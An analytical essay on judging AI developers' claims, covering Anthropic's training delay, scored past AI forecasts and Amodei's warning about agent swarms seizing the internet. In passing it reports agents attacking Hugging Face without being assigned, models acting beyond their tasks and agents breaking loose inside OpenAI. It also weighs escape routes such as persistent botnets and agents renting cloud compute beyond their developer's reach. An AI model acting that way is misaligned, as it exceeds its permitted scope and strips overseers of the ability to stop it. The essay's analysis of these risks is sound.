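*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks was mainly to protect its next model from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had forced the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according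 to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

The cost of the delay depends on what the new model would have earned. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week. If the model would have raised that by 20%, a six-week delay would cost about $1.5 billion, or a little over 1% of the company's cash. That is a real sacrifice, though Anthropic can easily afford it. Losing customers to OpenAI for good could cost much more.

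Anthropic's new shareholders could not have prevented it either. According to the cover of the prospectus, the seven founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Anthropic's legal form requires it to weigh the public benefit against profit. Amodei can therefore accept a loss for the sake of safety more easily, and has less room to blame investors if he doesn't.

There are three reasons not to read too much into the delay. First, better security protects Anthropic's trade secrets as well as the public, so a company with no fear of AI might also have paid for it. Second, outsiders do not know the original schedule, and a company could present an ordinary technical delay as a safety measure. Third, Amodei revealed the delay 11 days after the shares began trading. If he had announced it before the sale, investors could have offered less for the shares, which would have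 made the announcement a more convincing signal.

Amodei's earlier examples raise a similar problem. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei defended Anthropic's record by saying that it had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. Both decisions probably cost Anthropic revenue. But according to Mills, the company has told investors that it once underestimated how much computing power it would need. A shortage might therefore also have made it easier to hold back an expensive model.

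The release pause limits what customers can do with new models, but it would slow research only if Anthropic's staff also stopped using them. The 14-day wait before a new frontier model can be used to improve later ones is aimed at that problem, but it is less than a quarter as long as the 60 to 90 days Amodei has proposed as an industry rule.

A less flattering explanation also fits most of these acts. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behavior that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, and only then pause to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month by then. If CA23 is right, a six-week delay now could be an early use of the lead, or a minor adjustment in a race Anthropic still intends to win.

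Soares thinks that anyone who believed what Anthropic's leaders say they believe would do far more. He thinks a company that sets out to build superintelligence has a duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that supposedly force it to. Amodei could reply that he is trying to do this by asking for a law. But he hopes to gain a year or two for safety work, and six weeks is only 6–12% of that.

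Anthropic has partly met Sacks's challenge, because it slowed down before any law required it to and accepted a cost that a purely cynical company would probably have avoided. OpenAI stopped training the model involved in the July attack and promised to admit evaluators, but the attack had already given it strong reasons to do both. The evaluators now inside Anthropic could make the next delay more convincing by recording a training run's planned date in advance, then reporting when it began and why it was late.

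## How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts, like delays, are hard to check unless someone recorded the details in advance. To check a forecast, outsiders need its original wording, a deadline, a clear definition of the predicted outcome and, ideally, a probability. Developers' forecasts usually lack at least one of these.

Forecasts often lack a clear deadline. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* observed in February 2025 that "a few years" is near enough to excite people and far enough away for most of them to forget the promise. Demis Hassabis had just said that AGI was "probably a handful of years away", and in July 2026 he wrote that it could arrive within "a few short years". These phrases are too vague to show whether his expected date had moved closer, stayed the same or slipped.

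### A 60% chance of a famous proof

In 2024 a forecaster posting as Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. No model solved one in 2025.

The standard grade for a forecast with a probability is the Brier score. Let *p* be the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then:

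Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a confident and wrong one, and someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. McLau's forecast scores 0.6² = 0.36. Forecasters in a 2018–2019 tournament on AI questions averaged 0.146, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). But a single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a true probability of 60% fail to happen 40% of the time.

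The score has a useful property, which is that exaggerating makes it worse on average. If a forecaster privately believes the probability is *q* but announces *p*, the score they should expect is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 30% but announces 60% can expect to lose an extra 0.09 per forecast.

Less than eleven months after McLau's deadline, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. This doesn't change McLau's score, because the proof came too late and Claude is not an o-series model. The score of 0.36 correctly reflects McLau's overconfidence about 2025, but not how near the event was. McLau would have scored the same if no AI had ever solved such a problem, and a sceptic who said 2% because they expected the first solution in 2060 would have scored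 almost perfectly.

Asking about several deadlines recovers most of what a single one loses. In this example the question is whether any AI will have solved a Millennium Prize problem, and all the percentages except the 60% are invented:

| Deadline | Solved by then? | Optimist's forecast and score | Sceptic's forecast and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | No | 60%: 0.36 | 2%: 0.0004 |
| End of 2026 | Yes | 75%: 0.06 | 5%: 0.90 |
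| End of 2027 | Yes | 85%: 0.02 | 10%: 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.15 | 0.57 |

The optimist does much better overall, despite doing much worse on the first question. A forecaster who names only one date gets no credit for the later rows.

Organizers of forecasting tournaments have experts write questions that can be read only one way. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cautions that real situations are messier, and the best-known forecast by the head of an AI developer is a good example.

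### Ninety percent of which code?

On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of the code. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) omitted the "may" and described him as predicting that AI would write all code within a year.

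The deadline for the 90% forecast was therefore September 10, 2025. Amodei gave no probability, but the AI safety group Redwood Research supplied a reasonable one in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It treats "three to six months" as a best guess of about four and a half months, which implies roughly a 65% chance by the sixth month. A missed forecast at 65% gets a Brier score of 0.42.

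Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of "the code" was wrong on nearly any reading, though how wrong depends on what "the code" means. He was answering a question about jobs, so listeners would naturally have thought of the code that programmers everywhere are paid to write. AI wrote far less than 90% of that. Redwood Research chose a more generous reading and looked only at Anthropic. About seven months after the forecast, it estimated that AI wrote around half of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. On a minority of teams, the share was about 90%. If single-use scripts are counted, the share for the whole company might also have been close to 90%.

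Anthropic's staff gave imprecise answers at the time about how much of the company's code AI wrote. Boris Cherny, who runs its coding agent, Claude Code, said that "most code" came from the agent but would not give a percentage, according to Michigan Public (2025). Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all its code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams". Redwood Research was more troubled by Amodei's failure to say clearly that he had been wrong than by the forecast itself.

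In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, fourteen months after Amodei's forecast. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its method misses some of Claude's work and the remainder includes code generated by other software. AI's real share may therefore have reached 90% by then, but this is one company, and it has every reason to use its own product. Amodei was right about the direction, but his timeline was too short by a factor of two or more.

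AI can write most of the code without people writing any less, so even a correct forecast would have been weaker evidence about jobs than it seemed. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% is 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024 (0.2 × 8). In the same answer, Amodei said he expected programmers to keep deciding what to build and how to design it, and to become more productive until AI took over those tasks too. So far, that part of his forecast has been more accurate than the percentage.

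### The developers' wider record

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | A limited service opened in Austin in June 2025 | Wrong by more than five years |
| Musk, 2024: AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | AI was better than people at some things and worse at others | Mostly wrong |
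| Altman, January 2025: agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | They did in programming, and hardly anywhere else | Partly right |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | About half of merged code at Anthropic a month later | Wrong, too early |
| Zuckerberg, spring 2025: AI writes most of the code for certain Meta projects in 12–18 months | Autumn 2026 | Likely, judging by Anthropic, but only Meta has the data | Unverified |
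| OpenAI, autumn 2025: an automated "research intern" | September 2026 | OpenAI says it got there | Right, by its own measure |
| OpenAI, November 2025: AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 | End of 2026 | AI proved the Riemann hypothesis | Much too cautious |
| Musk, 2025: superintelligence that year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not so far | Open for a few more weeks, probably wrong |
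| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | World-class results in mathematics, but not yet in most fields | Open |

Musk has the worst record here. For about a decade he has promised that the cars Tesla's customers own will drive themselves, but they still need an attentive driver. Tesla's robotaxis, however, had covered over 3.3 million miles without a human supervisor by October 2026. In 2025 he also forecast that superintelligence would appear by December 31 "for sure", which means a probability of 100%, so if it doesn't, that forecast gets the worst possible Brier score.

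Altman wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks later he was telling excited fans to lower their expectations. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, judges that the forecast failed, although the word "may" meant that no outcome could have proved it wrong. He describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to pick an option from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. Agents did better in programming, where Claude Code was earning money at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025.

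OpenAI's two forecasts went better. On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built its research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, the post also reports that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The claim is still fair, since an intern can need help, but it would be more convincing if an outside grader had tested it against a definition fixed in advance.

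The forecast about discoveries is the strongest evidence in the table that developers don't always exaggerate. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI expected very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The first prediction was literally correct, since a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can presumably also make small discoveries, but it greatly understated what AI would do in 2026. At least in mathematics, the second prediction came true more than a year early.

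Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI will be the hardest to grade, because it requires Nobel-level ability "across most disciplines". One reader pointed out that the forecast covers only the kind of work a laureate might do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, not Nobel-level discoveries, which take people years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis goes well beyond that, but in only one discipline. Agents did poorly on the open-ended projects that Kapoor's team set, which counts against the forecast. Anthropic could help by saying now which tests would settle the question.

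A table like this favors famous forecasts, which are often famous because they failed. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019, when language models could barely produce a coherent paragraph, he and some colleagues expected models to hold conversations, help people program and earn billions of dollars within five years. All of that happened. We have only his recollection of the prediction, but anyone who acted on it in 2019 would have been right about the field's most important trend.

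### Outsiders missed in both directions

In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about the future of AI and other global risks. One question was about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than McLau's 0.36.

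The olympiad was one of several misses. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain this, because both groups were far too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual superforecasters and experts also did no better than a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

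By 2025, people making public predictions tended instead to overestimate AI. Jessica Taylor, who writes on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, collects AI predictions each year and grades the old ones. At the end of 2025 she graded eleven predictions about that year. One was correct, one was partly correct, and nine were false or mostly false. Eight of those nine were overestimates. One person thought that Manus, a start-up's agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but the best score was 37.2%.

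Taylor warns that people who think AI is about to do something amazing are more likely to say so publicly. So her finding describes the predictions for 2025 that people talked about, not the views of everyone who follows AI.

The one correct prediction came from a sceptic, Gary Marcus. He and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, had agreed on a list of difficult tasks, and Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025. One reader of Taylor's review commented that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do one of the tasks, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, but that would not have changed the grade. Taylor's own 2023 forecast was too sceptical. She expected that in 2025 AI would still fail at a certain word puzzle, or something similar and equally easy for people, but models solved it.

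*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is unusually easy to grade because it contains many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the AI Futures Project compares the scenario with what happened and publishes every verdict in a spreadsheet. On the measurable predictions, it found that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so a year of the scenario took about 18 months. Weighting the fifteen predictions equally gives a higher figure, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which the group considers less central.

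Most of AI 2027's descriptions of 2025 were accurate, including agents that impressed people in demonstrations but bungled ordinary tasks. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the actual lead was two months at most. The AI Futures Project was also surprised by slow progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model had reached only about 81% by the end of the year.

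One of the low grades may be unfair. The scenario's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research used too high a starting value for early 2025, because METR had not yet published a study suggesting that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The AI Futures Project (2026) argues that the estimate therefore scored badly even though AI's contribution grew a lot during the year. The group lengthened its timelines over 2025, then shortened them sharply after METR's assessment of Anthropic, so a grade given this winter might be quite different.

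The predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) have held up fairly well so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) checks eight of them. Three were on track: better performance on office work, steady growth in the effective computing power behind models, and enormous investment. One was wrong. Aschenbrenner expected models that anyone can download to fade away as American companies kept their methods secret, but Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the best closed models. Two remained open, including AGI by 2027, and two were about years too far off to judge.

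The grader used Claude for much of the research and runs a website that promotes the scorecard, so the verdicts are worth checking. One already relies on an outdated figure. The scorecard counts revenue against Aschenbrenner, who had sketched a rate of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and it puts Anthropic's rate at $19–20 billion in the spring. Anthropic's rate had reached $65 billion by August.

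### Sixty years of dates

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His forecast was too early by at least four decades.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. Because that predicted date stayed about 20 years away for six decades, we can learn almost nothing about AI from it.

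This suggests a test that doesn't require waiting for AGI. If a forecaster has a real basis for a prediction, the predicted date should stay roughly the same over time or move in response to evidence. Shane Legg passes easily, having kept to 2028 for more than a decade. Amodei's result depends on which of his forecasts is the starting point. In March 2025 his company wrote that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. By June 2026 he was talking about another year or two, or mid-2027 to mid-2028. On that comparison, his date slipped by almost a year in fifteen months, a problem similar to Simon's.

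But in that same March he told the Council on Foreign Relations that it would take "another two years, three years, maybe four", and that he was perhaps 70 or 80% confident. That range, 2027 to 2029, includes everything he said in June 2026, so his date hasn't slipped. This version is also easier to score because it includes a probability. A forecast of 75% scores 0.06 if powerful AI exists by March 2029 and 0.56 if it doesn't.

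### Do errors depend on the kind of claim?

The best evidence on this comes from a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's progress over 2025. Most said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Question about 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
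|---|---|---|
| Score on open-ended machine learning problems (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Score on very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on real programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on hacking contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion a year | $30.4 billion a year |
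| OpenAI raises its rating of biological and similar risks to "high" | 30% chance | It did |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, where they had past scores to extend. They did worse on what happened outside the laboratory, underestimating revenue and overestimating public concern, which barely grew. Revenue grew almost twice as fast as even these enthusiasts expected. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that correcting it would have raised their revenue forecast only to about $19 billion.

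Together with the developers' record, this shows a rough pattern. Forecasts have tended to be too early for agents or cars doing a whole job without supervision, such as Tesla's robotaxis and Altman's digital workers, and too late for hard problems with checkable answers, such as the olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis. Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts roughly this. The revenue figures fit their view less well, because companies and individuals started paying for AI much faster than expected. But these customers may have been buying help with tasks rather than replacements for workers, in which case both results make sense.

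The sample is far too small to establish any of this. The developers' table has nine forecasts, and six have clear outcomes. Three of those six were too early, including two by Musk. Most forecasts had no probability attached, and several were about the same agents in the same year, so those were likely to succeed or fail together.

A longer record also has too few predictions on each topic to show reliably where a forecaster does better. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It did best on the AI industry, with seven hits out of ten, and was among its worst on geopolitics, with one out of four. If skill were equal in both areas, shuffling the same eight hits among the fourteen predictions would still produce a gap at least this large about 17% of the time. The report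 attributes most of its misses to timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. It graded this a miss in 2024, but spending later reached that level.

Forecasts of harm have the thinnest record. Brundage wrote in 2025 that AI capable of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths would seemingly arrive that year. Taylor grades this "likely false" because there was no strong sign of it. But Brundage was predicting a dangerous capability rather than a disaster, and in the same year OpenAI decided that its models could meaningfully help a novice trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. A more lenient grader might call the forecast half right. Forecasts of harm are also harder to score than forecasts of benchmark results, because a good warning can lead people to prevent the harm.

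More forecasts would help, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. An earlier series of tournaments on world politics showed that scoring forecasts can identify people who are reliably more accurate than others. The only direct test so far of whether such people also judge the long run better was discouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on its 38 resolved questions and how worried they were about an AI catastrophe by 2100. The institute's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, after most of the dates that developers have given for AGI.

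## How to weigh a developer's forecast

Nobody can score forecasts about superintelligence yet, so readers need another way to decide how far a developer's word should move them. They can ask how much likelier the developer would be to make a statement if it were true than if it were false. This number is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(developer says it, given that it is true) ÷ P(developer says it, given that it is false)

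A reader who gives a claim a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 2 makes them 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. The figures in this table are illustrations, not measurements:

| Statement | Chance of hearing it if true | Chance of hearing it if false | Ratio | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sales pitch the company would make anyway | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
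| A warning that also helps the company | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| An admission against the company's interest | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% |

The admission would raise the reader's estimate the most, although the company probably wouldn't make it in either case. If the company says nothing, the reader should lower the estimate slightly, from 10% to about 8%.

A routine endorsement can be very weak evidence, as drug research shows. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which only 5% of company-sponsored reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 38% of nonprofit-sponsored ones. Suppose that half the drugs in each group were good. Since 95% of the company-sponsored reports avoided an unfavorable conclusion, at least 90% of those on bad drugs must have avoided one. The lack of an unfavorable conclusion in a company-sponsored report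 would therefore multiply the odds that the drug was good by at most 1.1, compared with up to 4.2 for a nonprofit-sponsored report.

A sincere forecast can also have a likelihood ratio of 1. If a researcher would have come to expect AGI by 2028 regardless of the evidence, her forecast shows what she believes but is not evidence that AGI will arrive by then.

### Why four leaders are not four witnesses

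On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for slower progress, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours. Suppose that each statement, taken alone, would double the odds that AI is becoming dangerous. Counting all four in full would multiply the odds by 16 and raise a reader's probability from 10% to 64%. That would be right only if the four had reached their views independently.

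Goldman shows what to do when they haven't. If *X* makes a claim and *Y* then agrees, the ratio for the two together is:

ratio for *X* × P(*Y* agrees with *X*, given that the claim is true) ÷ P(*Y* agrees with *X*, given that it is false)

If *Y* is equally likely to agree with *X* whether *X* is right or wrong, the last two terms cancel and *Y*'s opinion adds no evidence. This is true of a blind follower, but also of someone who backs *X* 40% of the time for reasons unrelated to the truth.

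The September endorsements were replies to Amodei's essay. Grech (2026) remarks in *Dario Is Right* that Musk lost nothing by writing his three-word reply. Altman, however, had evidence of his own, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he might have disagreed with Amodei if the company's records had looked harmless. If each of the three replies multiplied the odds by 1.2, the combined ratio would be about 3.5, and the reader's estimate would rise to 28%.

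*When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, argues that dependent opinions can still add evidence. They could do so if people choose well whom to follow, because an expert's following would then be evidence of the expert's reliability. Altman and Musk also compete with Amodei and employ people who could have found faults in his argument, so their agreement is stronger evidence than an admirer's.

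Readers should also check what the four agreed on. The headline of TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026) also mentions that Musk and Altman backed a slowdown. But the Altman remarks Grech quotes are about pacing and outside evaluators, and someone can support both without expecting agents to take over the internet.

### What a biased speaker can convey

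A biased speaker can convey some information even when lying carries no direct penalty and nobody can check the claims. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much.

In a simple version of their model, a developer knows how dangerous its technology is on a scale from 0 to 1. The government doesn't know, and considers every value equally likely. It chooses how strict to make the rules, also from 0 to 1, and wants the strictness to match the danger. The developer wants the rules to be stricter than that by a fixed amount *b*, its bias, perhaps because rules hurt its rivals more. The government knows *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants.

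The developer can't credibly report an exact number. If the government believed such reports, a developer with a bias of 0.1 would report a danger of 0.5 as 0.6. If the government learned to subtract 0.1, the developer would report 0.7, and so on.

A choice between "low" and "high" can work, because exaggerating then makes the rules much too strict even for the developer. Let *t* be the dividing line. The government answers each word with the middle of the range it covers, which is *t*/2 for "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 for "high". A developer exactly on the line wants *t* + *b*, and has to find the two answers equally good, so *t* + *b* must lie halfway between them:

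*t* + *b* = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" is at *t* = 0.3, and the government sets rules of 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A developer that knows the danger is 0.2 would like rules of 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, the developer truthfully says "low". Three different messages would be credible only with a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.25, *t* falls to zero, so a developer with that bias or more would say "high" whatever the danger, and nothing it says is credible.

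With a bias of 0.1, hearing the two words cuts the government's average loss by 63% compared with hearing nothing. But communication can always break down into "babbling", in which the speaker talks at random and the listener pays no attention (Dean, 2017, *Cheap Talk*, lecture notes, Columbia University). If the two sides' interests are directly opposed, cheap talk is no better than babbling, according to a game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare.

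The model is a reason to read Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe as "high" rather than as a measurement. It simplifies real life in two ways. In reality, the public doesn't know a developer's bias, which can change direction with the audience. The public also hears from the same developers repeatedly, so a reputation for exaggeration can hurt them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and claims that can be withheld but not faked at the other. A prospectus falls in between, because a false statement in it can lead to a lawsuit.

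A speaker with a larger bias has to do something costly to be believed. The economist Michael Spence explained how this works in the 1970s, using the example of education. The textbook chapter *Signalling* gives a version in which employers pay educated workers 5.5 and uneducated workers 2, and an education costs an able worker 1.5 and a less able one 4. Studying leaves the able worker with 4, more than the 2 paid without an education, but would leave the less able worker with only 1.5, so only the able worker studies. Employers can then rely on education as a sign of ability, even if it taught the worker nothing useful.

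The signal works because the two workers' costs differ. If studying cost everyone 1.5, everyone would do it and employers would learn nothing. Delaying a model can be a signal in the same way. Suppose a delay costs a company $1.5 billion in sales. A company that expects the extra safety work to save it $2 billion in damage expects to gain $500 million by delaying, while one that sees no danger expects to lose $1.5 billion. If the delay also protects trade secrets worth more than $1.5 billion, both companies would delay, and outsiders could infer nothing about their fears.

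### The warning about the internet

Amodei's warning that agents could take over the internet is a good case to try this on, because it has a date and many outsiders know the subject well.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's CEO said he feared that within 6 to 12 months (between March 12 and September 12, 2027), a swarm as misaligned as the July agents but more capable might be able to take control of the whole internet through a lasting botnet. He did not predict that agents would do this, and he gave no probability. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), an Axios report from that morning, left out the condition about misalignment in its one-line summary, which said that swarms could take over the internet "as soon as six months from now".

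Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Axios that the more useful question is what "take over" means in practice, according to Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. The warning could mean at least two things:

- **Control**: agents could seize most of the internet's networks and hold them while defenders tried to remove them.
- **Damage**: agents could do $100 billion of damage through hijacked computers, with nobody directing them.

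It takes much less to cause damage than to take control. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that a faulty update from a single cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world in 2024. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already do "many billions in damage" by breaking into a few widely used software providers.

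Amodei had something to gain and something to lose from his warning. It advertises the power of models like Anthropic's and supports the rules he wants. But it also angered President Trump, who called the premise a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech, and it came six weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares. Karpf notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei's main example was a competitor's accident, which Anthropic could publicize with little harm to itself, but he also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that the company had disclosed in July that three of its own models had acted beyond their tasks.

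Outsiders can check some steps of his argument:

| Step | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| A swarm attacked targets that nobody had assigned | Yes, METR and OpenAI both published investigations |
| Similar incidents happened at other companies | Yes, several companies have disclosed them |
| AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer | Partly; METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, but much of the evidence is secret |
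| Agents in 2027 could take over the internet | No, only people with access to unreleased models can test this |
| Those agents will be as misaligned as July's | Not yet, though the best public models now rarely cheat |

A reader who has already taken METR's investigation into account shouldn't count it again because Amodei cites it. His forecast adds only what he knows from unreleased models, and he didn't say what that was. Sabin thinks Amodei was extrapolating from the July agents, whose safety filters OpenAI had switched off for the test. METR later largely confirmed what Amodei had said about the speed of progress, which counts in his favor. But Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is "not meaningfully independent" of Anthropic. That is a reason to trust METR's confirmation less than its account of the July attack, which OpenAI's report supports.

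Security experts disagree about the warning. Dhamani says taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel calls a malicious swarm "far-fetched". Jack Nelson of Ivanti argues that thousands of agents making decent decisions at machine speed could do serious harm without being perfect. All three work for companies that sell security, and fear of swarms should increase those companies' sales, so the doubts deserve slightly more weight than the warnings.

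The most important disagreement is about where the agents would run. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little once the devices are hijacked, but a swarm needs models and computing power. A company that provides the models can cut the swarm off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that today's best models need huge data centers, so they could not easily start running elsewhere. He would take the danger more seriously if there were evidence that a model could copy itself to other systems.

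These are good reasons to doubt that a takeover would persist, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could be large. The hijacked devices would need only ordinary malware, and the models directing them could stay in a few data centers. Someone would also have to notice the takeover before cutting the models off, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, suggests that an agent could rent computers from a cloud company, so that its developer could no longer switch it off. Providers would also lack control over models that anyone can download, although somebody would still have to pay for the computing power.

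Control by September 2027 therefore looks very unlikely, and damage looks considerably more likely than control. A reader might start at 2% for control and 20% for damage. Amodei has warned about AI for years and might well have written something alarming anyway, so a likelihood ratio of 2 for his private knowledge seems generous. It would raise the probabilities to about 4% and 33%. The starting figures are rough guesses, and they affect the result more than Amodei's statements do.

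### What would settle it by September 2027

An actual takeover would confirm the warning, but tests could do so much more safely:

- **Evidence for control**: in a sealed-off copy of many real networks, agents take over without human help, move the models that direct them to computers outside their developer's control, and hold on for a month against professional defenders.
- **Evidence for damage**: in a similar test, agents break into several major software suppliers and get a harmful update ready to send to customers.
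- **Evidence against both**: the strongest internal models, with safeguards off and a large budget, keep failing at an early step.

A year without $100 billion of damage from agents would be only weak evidence that they can't cause it. Suppose that agents able to do that much damage would have a 20% chance of doing it by the deadline. If nothing happened, a reader who had thought it 33% likely that agents were able to do it should lower that estimate only to 29%.

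Goldman points out that a claim only experts can judge today may later be one that anyone can check. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Most people won't be able to check Amodei's claim in this way unless there is a disaster or someone publishes test results. In November Amodei wrote that outside evaluators had begun working with Anthropic. The company could announce the tests and the pass marks now and let the evaluators report the results in September.

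### Deferring too much, and dismissing too much

People who have seen unreleased models know things that others don't. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of the same name, describes agents breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, about two months before the company told the public. In June, a well-informed employee could have made a better forecast than any outsider.

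But such an employee would not necessarily know much about the internet's defenses. Amodei knows more than Lee about Anthropic's next model but probably less about botnets, and the warning depends on both kinds of knowledge. In January, Fortune (2026) similarly judged that Amodei had been largely accurate about when certain AI capabilities would arrive but less reliable about their effects.

Deferring to insiders doesn't always give an answer, because insiders can disagree. Zuckerberg can see Meta's unreleased models, and he opposes the joint slowdown that Amodei wants. Deference could also reward secrecy. If readers trusted a developer more because it had evidence they couldn't see, the developer would gain by publishing less.

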